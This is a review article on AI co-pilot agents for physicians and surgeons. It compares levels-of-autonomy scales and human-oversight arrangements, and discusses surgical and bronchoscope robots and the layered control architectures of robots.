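# AI agents as co-pilots for professionals in robotics and healthcare: design, autonomy levels and human oversight

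## What a co-pilot agent is and what human oversight means

A co-pilot agent is an AI system that shares a task with a trained professional who remains responsible for it. In a hospital it might draft a prescription for a physician to sign, or hold tissue out of the way while a surgeon cuts. Outside medicine it might steer a robot arm for an operator in another room. Older decision aids only give a score or a warning, whereas an agent can also act on what it finds. This is why people disagree about how much an agent should do before a person checks its work.

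### Agents and the loop they run

Researchers do not agree on what counts as an agent. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) traces the disagreement back to the 1970s and finds it among leading companies today. OpenAI's definition stresses doing tasks independently on a user's behalf, while Anthropic's stresses that a language model directs its own steps and tool use. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) looks for what definitions have in common and defines an agent as a software system, containing one or more AI models, that operates in an environment and takes actions within it. For professional work, the definition also needs to specify that an agent pursues a goal over several steps by observing, choosing actions and carrying them out.

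A co-pilot agent works in a repeated cycle called the perception-planning-action loop. Suppose a patient with diabetes takes metformin, a drug that the kidneys clear from the body. In the perception step, an agent connected to the hospital's records finds a new blood test showing that the patient's kidneys have weakened. In the planning step, it checks the result against earlier tests and the dosing rules, works out that the current dose is too high, and prepares three options, with a halved dose listed first. In the action step, the agent sends the order to the pharmacy once the physician has chosen an option and signed it. The next blood test starts the cycle again.

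The robotic example is a co-pilot for operations such as endoscopic submucosal dissection, proposed in *How can reasoning capability empower the AI copilot robot in endoscopic surgery* (Wang, Bai and Ren, 2026). In this procedure, the surgeon cuts a growth out of the lining of the gut through an endoscope, while a forceps keeps the loosened flap of tissue under tension so that the knife can reach the layer beneath. The surgeon tells the robot to pull the flap back. A vision-language-action model (a model that takes images and a verbal instruction and outputs robot movements) uses the video to identify the shape of the tissue and the position of the instruments, then sets a direction for each instrument. In the proposed design, a second model of the same kind turns those directions into movements of the arm. The process repeats as the video changes, for example when the tissue stretches, tears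 or starts to bleed.

The two loops run at very different speeds. Wang and colleagues list response times under a second as a goal designers have yet to reach, while a dose change can usually wait an hour for a signature. This difference limits what a person can usefully do in each.

Researchers use the word "copilot" for systems with different degrees of autonomy. Wang and colleagues use it for a robot that carries out limited movements itself under a surgeon's supervision. Feng and colleagues apply it to the lowest of their five levels of autonomy, where the user runs the whole workflow and the assistant helps on request. They also argue that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability. A developer can require a very capable agent to consult its user before every action, or let a weak one run unattended on a simple, narrow task. If they are right, a hospital needs to know more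 than how capable a model is to decide how much to delegate to it.

### Four functions

To call a machine "autonomous" leaves open which part of the job it has taken over. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) writes standards for electrical equipment, and its *Medical electrical equipment* (2017) offers a way to be more exact. It describes autonomy through four functions: generating options, selecting one, executing it and monitoring the result. Robotics standards had used the phrase "degree of autonomy" since 1994, but according to *Performance and Capability Assessment in Surgical Subtask Automation* nobody had defined it properly until the IEC did. In the two examples the functions fall out like this:

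| Function | Medication change | Arm that holds tissue |
|---|---|---|
| Generate | Agent: halve the dose, switch drugs, or repeat the test first | Agent: possible directions of pull for each instrument |
| Select | Physician | Surgeon chooses the task; agent chooses small movements within limits approved beforehand |
| Execute | Agent sends the order, but only after the physician signs | Agent moves the arm; surgeon can override it at any moment |
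| Monitor | Agent checks later blood tests; physician follows the patient | Agent tracks tissue, tools and its own uncertainty; surgeon watches the video |

Selection is harder to assign than the table suggests. *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots*, a review of robots that the US Food and Drug Administration has cleared for sale, distinguishes between robots that offer several plans for the surgeon to choose from or revise, and robots that pick the best plan themselves, subject to the surgeon's approval. The surgeon approves a plan in both cases, but a surgeon who is shown only one can agree to it without comparing it with others.

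A system that generates the options also influences the choice. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), in *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), notes that a recommendation rests on a chain of earlier automated steps, such as deciding which data are relevant. A person who accepts the output mainly because a machine produced it has, in effect, left the decision to the machine. In the medication example, the physician selects one of three options, but if the agent has overlooked a note saying that the patient stopped taking metformin last month, none of them will reflect it. *The robotic PIANO*, a review of human factors in robotic surgery, uses a different four-way split (acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision, implementing an action). This split makes dependence on earlier automated steps easier to spot because it treats gathering information as a task that a machine can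 take over separately.

### In the loop, on the loop, outside the case

With a human in the loop, an action takes effect only after a person approves it. The physician's signature is an approval gate, a point where the agent must stop until a professional accepts, edits or rejects what it proposes. With a human on the loop, the agent acts while a person watches and can intervene. The tissue-holding arm mostly works this way, because a surgeon who had to approve every millimetre of traction would gain little from handing over the forceps.

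These terms describe a person's relation to one action, so a single procedure can involve both. In laser eye surgery, as *Surgery 4.0* describes it, the surgeon sets the parameters and docks the patient's eye to the machine. The lasers then cut the flap and reshape the cornea in a programmed sequence while the surgeon supervises. The surgeon is in the loop for the plan and on the loop for the cutting.

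In some arrangements, nobody checks each patient or each movement, though people may still monitor the system as a whole. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes real-time oversight, in which someone corrects or halts a single output before it does harm, from systemic oversight, which addresses patterns across many cases. It also includes a third layer for enforcing regulations and contracts. One of its examples is software that looks for bleeding in head scans. A radiologist who corrects one patient's report is doing real-time oversight. A safety officer who reviews trends in missed bleeds and false alarms is doing systemic oversight, as is a committee that restricts the tool to certain groups of patients.

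A hospital could also run the medication agent this way. The agent would adjust doses by itself within an operating envelope, which is the stated set of tasks, patients, places and conditions in which it may act. A pharmacist would then review a month of changes at once. This review can prevent later errors, but it comes too late for a patient who has already taken a wrong dose.

### What a person needs for oversight to have an effect

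Putting a person in any of these positions does not guarantee effective oversight. The EDPS considers oversight effective only when it tangibly improves outcomes, for instance by preventing harm, and thinks the mere presence of a human is unlikely to achieve this. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) propose that an overseer needs the power to change what the system does or causes, enough knowledge of the situation, self-control (which includes staying awake and attentive) and the intention to do the job properly. In practice, a professional needs information, competence, time, authority and a working means of intervention.

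Information has to reach the person, and the person has to notice it and interpret it correctly. Gaube and colleagues treat these as three separate preconditions, and each can fail on its own. The physician may have the kidney result on the screen but miss it among forty others. When smoke or blood covers the surgeon's camera, the robot that Wang and colleagues propose would rely more on scans taken before the operation, so the surgeon would have the least information when the robot is using older data.

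Sterz and colleagues leave competence out of their formal definition because they think knowledge and the ability to act already imply it, but they doubt that anyone could oversee well without it. A physician who knows the disease will more easily spot a wrong diagnosis. Knowing how the software tends to fail is a separate skill that medical training does not necessarily teach.

Under time pressure, a person may not understand a warning that must be answered within seconds, or may not press the override button in time if the option lasts only an instant. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026), written for EU institutions, therefore suggests a maximum workload per shift and no other duties during oversight. An office that reviews benefit claims can follow the second suggestion, but a surgeon with a co-pilot arm cannot, because the surgeon is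 operating at the same time.

The authority described in the checklist includes a formal right to halt the entire system on suspicion of a wider fault, without risk of reprisal. People who have this right may still not use it, because overriding a machine that later proves correct can be embarrassing or worse.

The overseer's means of intervening must work. Sterz and colleagues use the term "pseudo-options" for controls that only seem to make a difference, for example because the stop button does not work or nobody in the workplace acts on what the overseer does. The intervention must also suit the situation. A button that freezes a robotic arm is of limited use if the arm is gripping bleeding tissue that somebody has to reach.

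Sterz and colleagues also treat power, knowledge and self-control as the conditions for moral responsibility. So, in their view, a physician whom the hospital names as overseer but who has eight seconds per order is not fully responsible for the errors they miss. The physician may still be legally responsible, and Sterz and colleagues warn against reading their definition as a legal one. Gaube and colleagues worry about the same arrangement, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but cannot prevent it.

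The EDPS checklist also states that a system that needs frequent human intervention to work properly has a deficient design and should not be in use. This is sensible advice, but it leaves the overseers of any acceptable system with very little to correct, and engineers have known for decades that this is also a problem.

### Where the problem comes from

The problem is older than present-day AI. In the 1970s, engineers wanted machines to find and recover objects on the seabed and handle tools there, at depths where divers risked their lives. Fully independent robots were out of reach, and steering every joint of a distant arm through murky water was slow. In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a Massachusetts Institute of Technology report, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) examined a middle course called supervisory control, in which a person gives instructions to a partly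 independent machine, its computer carries them out for a while, and the person watches and steps in when necessary. Wang and colleagues propose something close to this for work in a patient's abdomen.

Five years later, in *Ironies of Automation*, Lisanne Bainbridge (1983), a psychologist at University College London, described how such an arrangement affects the person. A designer who regards human operators as unreliable automates whatever can be automated, which leaves the operator to watch the machine and take over when it fails. Those failures are the rare and difficult cases, and automation has removed the everyday work that kept the operator able to deal with them.

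Bainbridge argues that manual skill fades without use, so a formerly expert operator who has spent months monitoring may take over as a beginner, possibly when something has already gone wrong and the task calls for more skill than usual. The operator may also lack knowledge of the current state of the process. Operators who ran plants by hand would come in a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing, but someone who must suddenly take over has no time to do this. Citing laboratory studies of vigilance, Bainbridge notes that even highly motivated people cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. And if the designers installed the computer because it decides better than the operator, it is unclear by what standard the operator should judge its decisions.

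She suggested several remedies. Operators could control the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on simulators. Machines should fail obviously, without masking a fault until it is beyond control. When a failure unfolds within seconds, the response has to be automatic. If no reliable automatic response exists and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she argued, the plant should not be built. She also concluded that the most successful automated systems may require the most spending on operator training, because operators rarely need to intervene in them.

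Bainbridge wrote about process plants, with some examples from aircraft cockpits, and she argued from other people's studies. Her argument applies to some co-pilot agents better than others. The half-hour limit on attention applies only weakly to a surgeon who cuts while a robotic arm holds the flap, because the surgeon is busy with the same tissue, though the surgeon may still lose the skill of holding the flap. A physician who signs a hundred correct dose changes in a row is much closer to the operator Bainbridge describes.

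### Three views and four questions

There are three broad views on how to divide work between the agent and the professional. The first is that a professional should approve every consequential act before it takes effect. The second is that the agent should do the work while a professional monitors it or reviews the result before it takes effect. The third is that, for some bounded tasks, the agent should complete individual cases without a professional looking at each one.

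They differ on four questions. The first is whether professionals catch an agent's errors when they look, or whether automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output against other available evidence, prevents this. If errors mostly get through, approval and supervision both lose much of their value. The second is whether the professional and the agent together do better than either alone. If reviewers spoil more correct outputs than they fix wrong ones, removing them from individual cases could help patients. The third is whether a person can take back control in time. Supervision of a moving robot depends on this more than on anything else. The fourth is who is responsible for harm when nobody looked at the case, or when somebody did but had no real chance of stopping the harm.

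## How levels of autonomy are defined and where present systems sit

A level of autonomy is a grade, often a number, that describes which parts of a task a machine performs and which are left to a person. Medicine and software now have several competing scales, and the same machine can be a 3 on one and a 4 on another. A claim that a robot has "reached level 4" therefore means little unless the scale is named.

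### Six levels for medical robots

Self-driving cars already had defined levels of autonomy but medical robots did not, so Yang, Cambias and colleagues (2017) proposed six in *Medical robotics* as a starting point for discussion. Later surgical scales adapt these levels. The paper names few products, so the devices given here for levels 2 and 3 follow the gradings in *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots*.

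- Level 0, no autonomy. The robot follows the operator's commands. The da Vinci system, which a surgeon steers from a console, belongs here. Scaling down the surgeon's hand movements does not change this, because the result is still the movement the surgeon wanted.
- Level 1, robot assistance. The person has continuous control and the robot adds some mechanical guidance. Examples are surgical robots with virtual fixtures (software limits that keep a tool inside a permitted zone) and powered leg devices that help the wearer balance.
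- Level 2, task autonomy. A person starts a specific task, the robot carries it out, and the person monitors and intervenes as needed. With the AquaBeam robot, the surgeon maps the prostate tissue to remove and a robotic waterjet removes it.
- Level 3, conditional autonomy. The robot works out a strategy, and the person chooses among several or approves the one it has selected. TSolution One plans how to shape a patient's bone for a hip or knee implant, then mills the bone while the surgeon watches.
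- Level 4, high autonomy. The robot makes medical decisions under a doctor's supervision, like a trainee surgeon operating under a senior one.
- Level 5, full autonomy. The robot performs an entire operation and needs no human. Yang and colleagues called this science fiction.

Each step between these levels changes something different. From level 1 to 2, the person's control changes from continuous to occasional. From 2 to 3, the machine takes over the planning. Level 4 adds medical judgement, and level 5 can also add a wider range of work, since Yang and colleagues envisage a machine that could do everything a general surgeon does. A device can be advanced in one of these respects and not at all in another, in which case two careful people may well assign it different levels.

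### Grading each function separately

The IEC avoids this problem by looking at each of the four functions (generating, selecting, executing and monitoring) separately. It gives manufacturers three methods of classification: a verbal description, a binary one and a weighted score for each function. It then works through six devices, including a robot that reshapes bone, a surgeon-controlled robot and an automated external defibrillator. The guidance is not binding, and the IEC rules out using it as a basis for test procedures. The IEC also asks for care with the word "autonomous", because people use it for any high degree of autonomy without saying how high. The 0-to-5 scale in *Performance and Capability Assessment in Surgical Subtask Automation* is a deliberate simplification of this scheme.

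TSolution One shows what a single autonomy level leaves out. Its software generates a plan from the patient's anatomy, and the surgeon decides whether the robot should carry it out. The robot then mills the bone while the surgeon monitors a screen and the cutting tool. The system's level of 3 doesn't show that the machine and the surgeon each perform two of these four functions.

ARTAS iX, a robot that harvests hair follicles for transplants, is also at level 3. According to its maker, however, its software tracks each follicle and adjusts when the patient moves, so the machine does much of the monitoring as well. The level doesn't reflect this monitoring, which matters to anyone who shares Bainbridge's worry about people watching machines for long periods.

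AquaBeam is graded only level 2, below TSolution One, because the surgeon draws up the plan. Once the waterjet starts, though, the surgeon watches a machine remove tissue, much as with TSolution One.

### How many surgical robots sit at each level

*Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots* gives the most thorough count, covering 49 robots that the FDA cleared between 2015 and 2023. It puts 42 of them (86%) at level 1, four (8%) at level 2, three (6%) at level 3 and none at level 4 or 5. The three at level 3 are TSolution One, ARTAS iX and iSR'obot Mona Lisa. Mona Lisa proposes a plan for a prostate biopsy and positions the needle guide.

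The 86% needs careful interpretation because the review's scale starts at level 1 and has no separate level for robots that Yang and colleagues would put at level 0, such as the da Vinci. Some of the other gradings are also debatable. TMINI, a handheld tool for knee surgery that compensates for movements of the surgeon's hand, is at level 2 in the review, but it looks much like Yang and colleagues' level 1, where the robot helps and the person keeps continuous control.

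The review also reports a trend towards greater autonomy, but its clearance dates support only a modest one. Of the 34 robots first cleared in 2015 or later, 30 are at level 1, three are at level 2, and only one, TSolution One from 2015, is at level 3.

The percentages describe the market at the end of 2023, and there does not seem to be a newer count. *Applications of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Surgical Robotics* (Shahid, Fatima and colleagues, 2026), which searched the literature up to March 2026, still uses the figure of 49 robots. The review covers 220 studies on robots that learn, none of which reports a robot trained by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error, operating autonomously in a living person.

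### Why bone milling can be level 3 or level 4

*Surgery 4.0*, which appeared in August 2026, by contrast places laser eye surgery and robotic bone milling at level 4 and describes pacemakers and implanted defibrillators as working at level 5 "in all but name". On this view, hospitals have used highly autonomous machines for years. The FDA prefers the term "robotically-assisted surgical devices" to stress that the robots it clears have no autonomy. A bone-milling robot may therefore be classed as having no autonomy, conditional autonomy or high autonomy, depending on the source.

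Everyone agrees on what these machines do, but not on how to grade them. *Surgery 4.0* grades them by who carries out the step that changes the tissue. In laser eye surgery and bone milling, the machine does this while a surgeon supervises, so both get a high grade. Yang and colleagues are stricter, requiring a level 4 robot to make medical decisions. An eye laser makes none, because it only follows a programmed sequence. By their wording, it looks like level 2, where a person starts a task and then watches it. Bone milling is level 3 if software drew up the plan and level 2 if the surgeon did.

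The two scales also differ on where a pacemaker belongs. *Surgery 4.0* puts it at the top because it senses, decides and acts for years with no clinician in the loop. Yang and colleagues reserve the top level for a robot that can perform an entire operation, which a pacemaker does not do. A pacemaker is completely independent within a very small operating envelope, and a single scale does not represent both of these properties well.

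*Surgery 4.0* is right that machines already cut human tissue without anyone holding the tool, which people who treat surgical autonomy as a distant prospect tend to forget. But Yang and colleagues' rule seems more useful for judging AI agents, whose main novelty is that they can form a plan. A rule based only on who makes the cut could give the same grade to a laser running a fixed program and to a robot that decides where to cut.

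The choice of rule may eventually affect manufacturers' costs. Yang and colleagues cite a survey in which bringing a device to market cost an average of about $31 million by the FDA route that most surgical robots take, and about $94 million by the stricter route that some future robots may have to take. If regulators tie the route to the level of autonomy, manufacturers will have a reason to favour whichever scale assigns their robots a lower level.

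### The humanoid surgeon

*In vivo feasibility study of humanoid robots in surgery* (Liang, Thareja and colleagues, July 2026) reported that a humanoid robot had removed the gallbladders of two live pigs. The robot, a general-purpose Unitree G1 about five feet tall, held laparoscopic instruments (long, thin tools that enter the abdomen through small ports). A senior surgeon controlled it from a console throughout, so it was not highly autonomous. The surgeon saw the camera's view in a headset and moved a hand controller, and software scaled these movements and converted them into movements of the robot's wrists.

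These operations are at level 0 as Yang and colleagues describe it, because the robot chose no part of the operation and its output was the surgeon's intended movement. One could argue for level 1, because the software also keeps each instrument pivoting at the point where it enters the body, a constraint that purpose-built surgical robots enforce mechanically. *Surgery 4.0* puts all remote manipulation at level 1, so the same operations would be level 1 on its scale.

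UC San Diego's *Surgeons Use Teleoperated Humanoid Robots to Perform Live Surgery* attributes one of the two operations to a "robot-robot team". According to the paper itself, a second humanoid briefly held the camera and pulled tissue aside in the first operation, but a human assistant did most of the bedside work in both. Surgeons placed the clips on the duct and artery by hand because no clip applier fitted the robot. The team had to set up, recalibrate or reposition the robot eight times in the first operation and four times in the second. Time at the controls fell from 56 minutes to 32, though with one surgeon and two animals it is hard to say why. The second pig had minor bile spillage and bleeding from the liver bed, which the team controlled.

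Robots that look less human have done more by themselves. Researchers at the Chinese University of Hong Kong (CUHK) report that their AI system, running on a conventional surgical robot, autonomously pulled back tissue, picked up gauze and clipped blood vessels in a live animal. In the pig trials of *An Expertise Transfer Framework For Autonomous Surgical Assistance* (2026), a robot arm steered the camera using only the video while a surgeon removed a kidney. Both systems look like level 2 for these tasks, as does an experimental gallbladder robot for clipping and cutting. The next section explains the gallbladder robot's design.

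### Scales for software agents

A software agent has no tissue to cut, so its scale has to look at something else. Feng and colleagues look at the user and define five levels by the role that remains:

- An operator (level 1) plans and runs the work, and the agent helps on request.
- A collaborator (level 2) shares the planning and the work with the agent, and can take over the agent's part at any time.
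- A consultant (level 3) gives feedback and preferences and can pause the agent, but may have no way to take over directly.
- An approver (level 4) hears from the agent only when it is stuck, needs something such as a password, or reaches an action that requires a signature.
- An observer (level 5) can read the agent's activity logs and press an emergency off switch, and has no other control.

These levels are unusually specific about what the person can still do. For example, the user may lose the ability to take over in the step from collaborator to consultant, and the surgical levels do not cover that ability.

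*The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* (Zhu, Tian and colleagues, 2026) surveys medical agents, mainly in imaging, and uses three levels of autonomy. An assisted agent answers queries or fills in report templates, and a clinician confirms every decision. A cooperative agent breaks a task into parts and uses tools on its own initiative, and a clinician reviews the output before anyone acts on it. A fully autonomous agent runs the whole workflow, from checking the quality of a scan to scheduling the follow-up, and calls a person only for exceptions. Zhu and colleagues think no current system fully reaches this level.

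The Peterson Health Technology Institute (PHTI) published an autonomy scale for prescribing in February 2026, after a workshop with health systems, insurers, developers and federal agencies. In its example, high blood pressure, a level 1 device displays readings and the clinician decides what to do. At level 2, the AI recommends a change of medication and the clinician must approve it. At level 3, the AI tells patients to change their dose according to an approved algorithm, and clinicians intervene only if a safety threshold is crossed. At level 4, the AI starts and adjusts prescriptions with no clinician oversight. PHTI puts most existing products at level 1 or 2 and calls level 4 hypothetical.

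| Scale | What it measures | Where a required approval falls | Where it fails to align |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues, 0 to 5 | How much of a physical procedure and its planning the robot takes over | Level 3, for the strategy | The top level can also require breadth of skill, which the software scales ignore |
| IEC, no single ladder | Who performs each of four functions | Under "select" | Two devices with the same overall level can have different profiles |
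| Feng and colleagues, 1 to 5 | What role the user still has | Level 4, for consequential actions | Approval counts as high autonomy |
| Zhu and colleagues, 1 to 3 | How much of a clinical workflow runs without a clinician | Levels 1 and 2 | The top level still sends exceptions to a person, as PHTI's level 3 does |
| PHTI, 1 to 4 | How much oversight a clinician has of prescribing | Level 2 | The top level has no clinician, even for exceptions |

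The medication agent offers three options and needs the physician's signature to proceed. It rates 2 out of 4 on PHTI's scale. On Zhu and colleagues' scale it rates 2 out of 3, since it works on its own initiative but a clinician reviews the result. On Feng and colleagues' scale it rates 3 or 4 out of 5, because the physician chooses among options much as a consultant would, then signs as an approver would.

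On the two health scales, the agent looks closely controlled because the physician's signature counts as a limit on the machine. On Feng and colleagues' scale, it looks rather independent because the signature counts as a sign that the user does little else. Either can be true, depending on how much the physician looked at before signing. Feng and colleagues list meaningless rubber-stamping among the open problems of level 4.

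The names of levels can also mislead. PHTI calls its level 3 "supervised autonomy", a term that better fits an agent whose work a professional monitors or reviews before it takes effect. At this level, a dose change within the safety thresholds reaches the patient without a clinician seeing it, which is closer to autonomy without case review.

### Why a level is not a measure of skill or safety

A level of autonomy describes how a human and a robot divide the work, but not how well either does its share. The humanoid and the da Vinci Xi have the same level because a surgeon continuously controls both remotely. Liang and colleagues asked 13 surgeons to move pegs across a training board. The surgeons averaged 118 seconds and 1.3 errors with the da Vinci, 560 seconds and 6.3 errors with the humanoid, and 878 seconds with hand-held instruments alone. When the humanoid traced a circle 80 millimetres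 across, the tip of its instrument strayed by about 10 millimetres, whereas clinical robots are accurate to about 1 millimetre. The team's measurements therefore do not support what one of its surgeons told UC San Diego, that the humanoid is just as precise as a surgical robot.

A high level of autonomy does not imply advanced AI either. The review of cleared robots found no mention of machine learning in the FDA documents or marketing for TSolution One and Mona Lisa, two of the three robots at level 3. Cirq, which has machine-learning features according to its FDA documents, is at level 1.

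Feng and colleagues insist on this separation between autonomy and capability, but the results of their proposed test depend partly on capability. An evaluator runs the agent on a set of tasks with no help, then increases the user's involvement step by step until the agent passes. The involvement it needed determines its level. Two agents with identical rules about asking permission could then get different levels because one is better at the tasks.

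Safety depends heavily on what the machine is doing and where. A level 3 robot that misjudges a hair follicle wastes a graft, but a surgeon who uses a level 0 robot badly can cut a bile duct. According to the review of cleared robots, its own levels cannot fully classify risk, because risk depends on the procedure. *Performance and Capability Assessment in Surgical Subtask Automation* addresses this by adding scales for the complexity of the surroundings and of the task. Moving pegs on a training board ranks lowest on both scales, and stopping acute bleeding in a living patient ranks highest. Success at moving pegs autonomously is little evidence that a robot could stop such bleeding.

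More autonomy can raise or lower risk. The IEC lists lower overall risk and faster reactions among the reasons for adding it, but also notes that airlines often introduced automation to control risk and that in numerous cases the added automation was a major contributor to a fatal accident. Among cleared surgical robots, all three at level 3 and three of the four at level 2 had clinical testing data, but only 13 of the 42 at level 1 did. With so few robots at the higher levels, these figures show only that a low level of autonomy does not guarantee thorough testing.

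A level is therefore most informative when stated with the conditions under which the agent operates. Feng and colleagues propose a similar idea, an "autonomy certificate", in which an outside body states the highest level at which an agent may operate with a given model, set of tools and environment. A change to any of these would require a renewal. For example, if a hospital let its medication agent write to a new database, the developer would have to apply again, even if the physician's role stayed the same.

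## How the loop is built in robots

Models that can interpret a scene and a spoken request are usually too slow to steer a moving robot arm directly, because the tissue or object it is handling can shift before the model responds. Engineers therefore tend to split the perception-planning-action loop into layers that run at different speeds. This split also affects where a professional can take part.

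### Four layers

*π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes a general-purpose model that the company Physical Intelligence runs on several kinds of robot arm. Suppose someone asks one of these robots to clean a kitchen.

The loop starts with sensing. The π0.7 model receives up to four camera views, each with up to six earlier frames a second apart, and the position of every joint. Working out where everything is from such raw readings is called "state estimation". π0.7 does this implicitly within its network, whereas surgical robots often calculate the positions of tools and bones explicitly.

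A slow planner then breaks the request into subtasks described in plain words, such as "open the fridge door". This description doesn't specify how the hand should grip the handle, so another model generates a subgoal image of what the cameras should show shortly if the subtask goes well. The model generates a new image whenever the subtask changes, and otherwise every four seconds.

The movement policy is a vision-language-action model with about five billion parameters. It takes the camera images, the words and the subgoal image, and outputs the next 50 small movements in one go. The robot carries out the first 15 or 25 of them and then switches to a fresh set. Most of the arms make 50 of these movements a second, so they switch every 0.3 or 0.5 seconds. A low-level controller drives the motors using a simple feedback rule that pushes each joint towards its target, harder when the joint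 is further away, and damps the motion to limit overshoot.

A person can take the planner's place by giving the robot spoken instructions. Ai and colleagues talked a robot through loading a sweet potato into an air fryer, one step at a time. They can then train the planner on those instructions so that the robot does the task without the person's help. But a spoken instruction affects only the next set of movements, so a correction can take half a second or more to reach the arm. That delay hardly matters when the robot is handling a fridge door, but a surgeon working beside an artery needs a faster way to stop it.

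Other recent systems divide the work similarly. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind system in which one model plans, tracks progress and retries failed steps, while another moves the robot. The humanoid in Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* has an extra, very fast network for balance and contact. The company's video shows it unloading and reloading a dishwasher for four minutes without help, but The Decoder's *Figure AI shows robot that really puts its hip into dishwasher duty* notes that Figure gave no error rate and did not say how many attempts the footage took.

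*From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution* (Yee, Oh and colleagues, 2026) reports removing the appendix from live rabbits with a simpler arrangement, in which a surgeon did much of the planner's job.

| Layer | π0.7 | Helix 02 | Rabbit appendectomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | Subtask in words, with a new subgoal image at least every 4 seconds | Slow model that interprets scenes and language | Surgeon presses a key for each phase |
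| Movement policy | New set of movements every 0.3 or 0.5 seconds on most arms | 200 joint targets a second | 5 steps a second |
| Low-level control | 50 steps a second on most arms, 20 on one | 1,000 commands a second | Arm controller with a speed cap of 50 millimetres a second |

Figure's *Helix*, about the humanoid's predecessor, gives the usual reason for the split, which is that vision-language models are general but slow, while movement policies are fast but narrow. Some evidence suggests that combining them helps. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot models, describes HiRT, a system in which a slow vision-language model guides a fast policy. This doubled the control frequency and raised success on dynamic tasks from 48% to 75%, while success on static tasks stayed about the same. The result on dynamic tasks is the relevant one for surgery, because most of what is inside a living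 body moves.

Small timing errors between sensors can undo these gains. Yee and colleagues recorded their demonstrations with sensors mounted on a surgeon's hand-held instruments. In the first version, the instrument's depth reading lagged about a third of a second behind its angle reading. A policy trained without correcting the lag safely lifted the appendix in 19% of simulated runs, compared with 81% for the corrected policy. Yet the uncorrected policy had a slightly lower average error on recorded data, so a developer who compared them only on that measure would have chosen the worse one.

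For procedures inside blood vessels, *Toward autonomous robotic-assisted and microrobotic surgery* (Yang, Kang and colleagues, 2026) recommends that software propose a plan for each subtask, a clinician approve it, and the robot carry it out under close supervision. Approval therefore happens at the slow layer, where a person has time to review the plan. To influence the movement itself, a professional has to share control with the fast layer.

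### Sharing one movement

In shared control, a person and an agent contribute to a robot's movement at the same time. The simplest way to combine them is a weighted average:

u = (1 − a)·u_human + a·u_agent

Here u is the command that reaches the robot, and a is the agent's share, between 0 and 1. Suppose a surgeon pushes an instrument forward at 10 millimetres a second while the agent, which detects tissue ahead, proposes 2. If a is 0.25, the instrument moves at 0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × 2 = 8 millimetres a second. If a is 0.75, it moves at 4.

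The average of the two commands can be worse than either one. If a doctor steers left at a fork in an airway while the agent steers right at the same rate, and a is 0.5, the instrument goes straight into the ridge between the branches. Letting go does not necessarily stop the robot either. If a is 0.75 and the agent proposes 8 millimetres a second, the robot still moves at 6 when the surgeon commands zero, so a stop control has to bypass the formula. A designer could lower a whenever the person and the agent disagree, but then the agent would help least when the person is making a mistake.

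Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *AI co-pilot bronchoscope robot*, avoid the average by giving the doctor and the agent different decisions. A bronchoscope is a thin, flexible tube with a camera at its tip, which a doctor guides through the airways of the lung. Their robotic version works in a cycle:

1. The doctor moves a hand controller into one of five regions, which stand for left, right, up, down and forward.
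2. A neural network receives this command together with the current camera image. The network has five output branches, one for each command, and the command switches on the matching branch.
3. That branch outputs two turning rates, for pitch and yaw, that should keep the tip in the middle of the airway.
4. Software converts the turning rates into pulls on tendons inside the tube, and four motors make those pulls. The camera then supplies a new image.

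The doctor chooses the airway, and the network calculates how the robot can enter it without touching the wall. The robot will go into the chosen airway even if the doctor has picked the wrong one.

The network learned by imitating a program, so no doctor had to give demonstrations. The team built virtual airways from CT scans and wrote the program to use the robot's exact position and the line down the middle of each airway. The program calculated the correct steering from a nearby point on that line and used a point further ahead to work out which of the five commands a doctor would give. The team then let the partly trained network steer, and the program supplied the correct action wherever the network had drifted. This gave the network practice at recovering from its own errors, which examples of perfect steering would not have provided.

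Virtual airways look different from real ones, so the team restyled the images to resemble real video and varied the lighting. It also added random errors to the doctor's commands whenever the tip was within a millimetre of the wall. The network then completed 56 of 60 paths (93.3%) through a simulated airway it had not trained on. It completed about 80% without the random variation, and about 32% without either the random variation or the restyling.

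The live test involved one pig, two paths, two doctors and eight trials. A doctor with less than five years of experience steered with the AI, and an expert with more than 20 years steered without it. Image error, which is how far the airway lies from the middle of the camera's view, averaged 11.38 pixels for the less experienced doctor and 16.26 pixels for the expert.

The test is much too small to support Zhang and colleagues' conclusion that the system lets novices examine lungs as expertly as experienced practitioners. With one doctor in each condition, it cannot separate the effect of the AI from the differences between the two doctors, and the comparison includes no runs in the pig by the less experienced doctor without the AI. The margins of error are a fraction of a pixel because they come from about 36,000 video frames. Since all those frames come from one animal, they show how steady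 those runs were but reveal little about how the results would vary with other pigs or doctors.

The measure also favours the AI, because the network learned to stay in the centre, while an expert may sometimes have reasons to leave it. The two doctors reached equally deep airways and got almost identical views. The test still supports the idea that this form of shared control can work in a living, breathing lung.

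Two years later, the evidence for such robots is still limited. *Artificial intelligence-assisted bronchoscopy for the diagnosis and treatment of pulmonary diseases* (Zhang, Qing and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer bronchoscope copilot from Shanghai, tested in phantoms (artificial airways) and animals. The paper also notes that AI-assisted bronchoscopy in general lacks large prospective trials.

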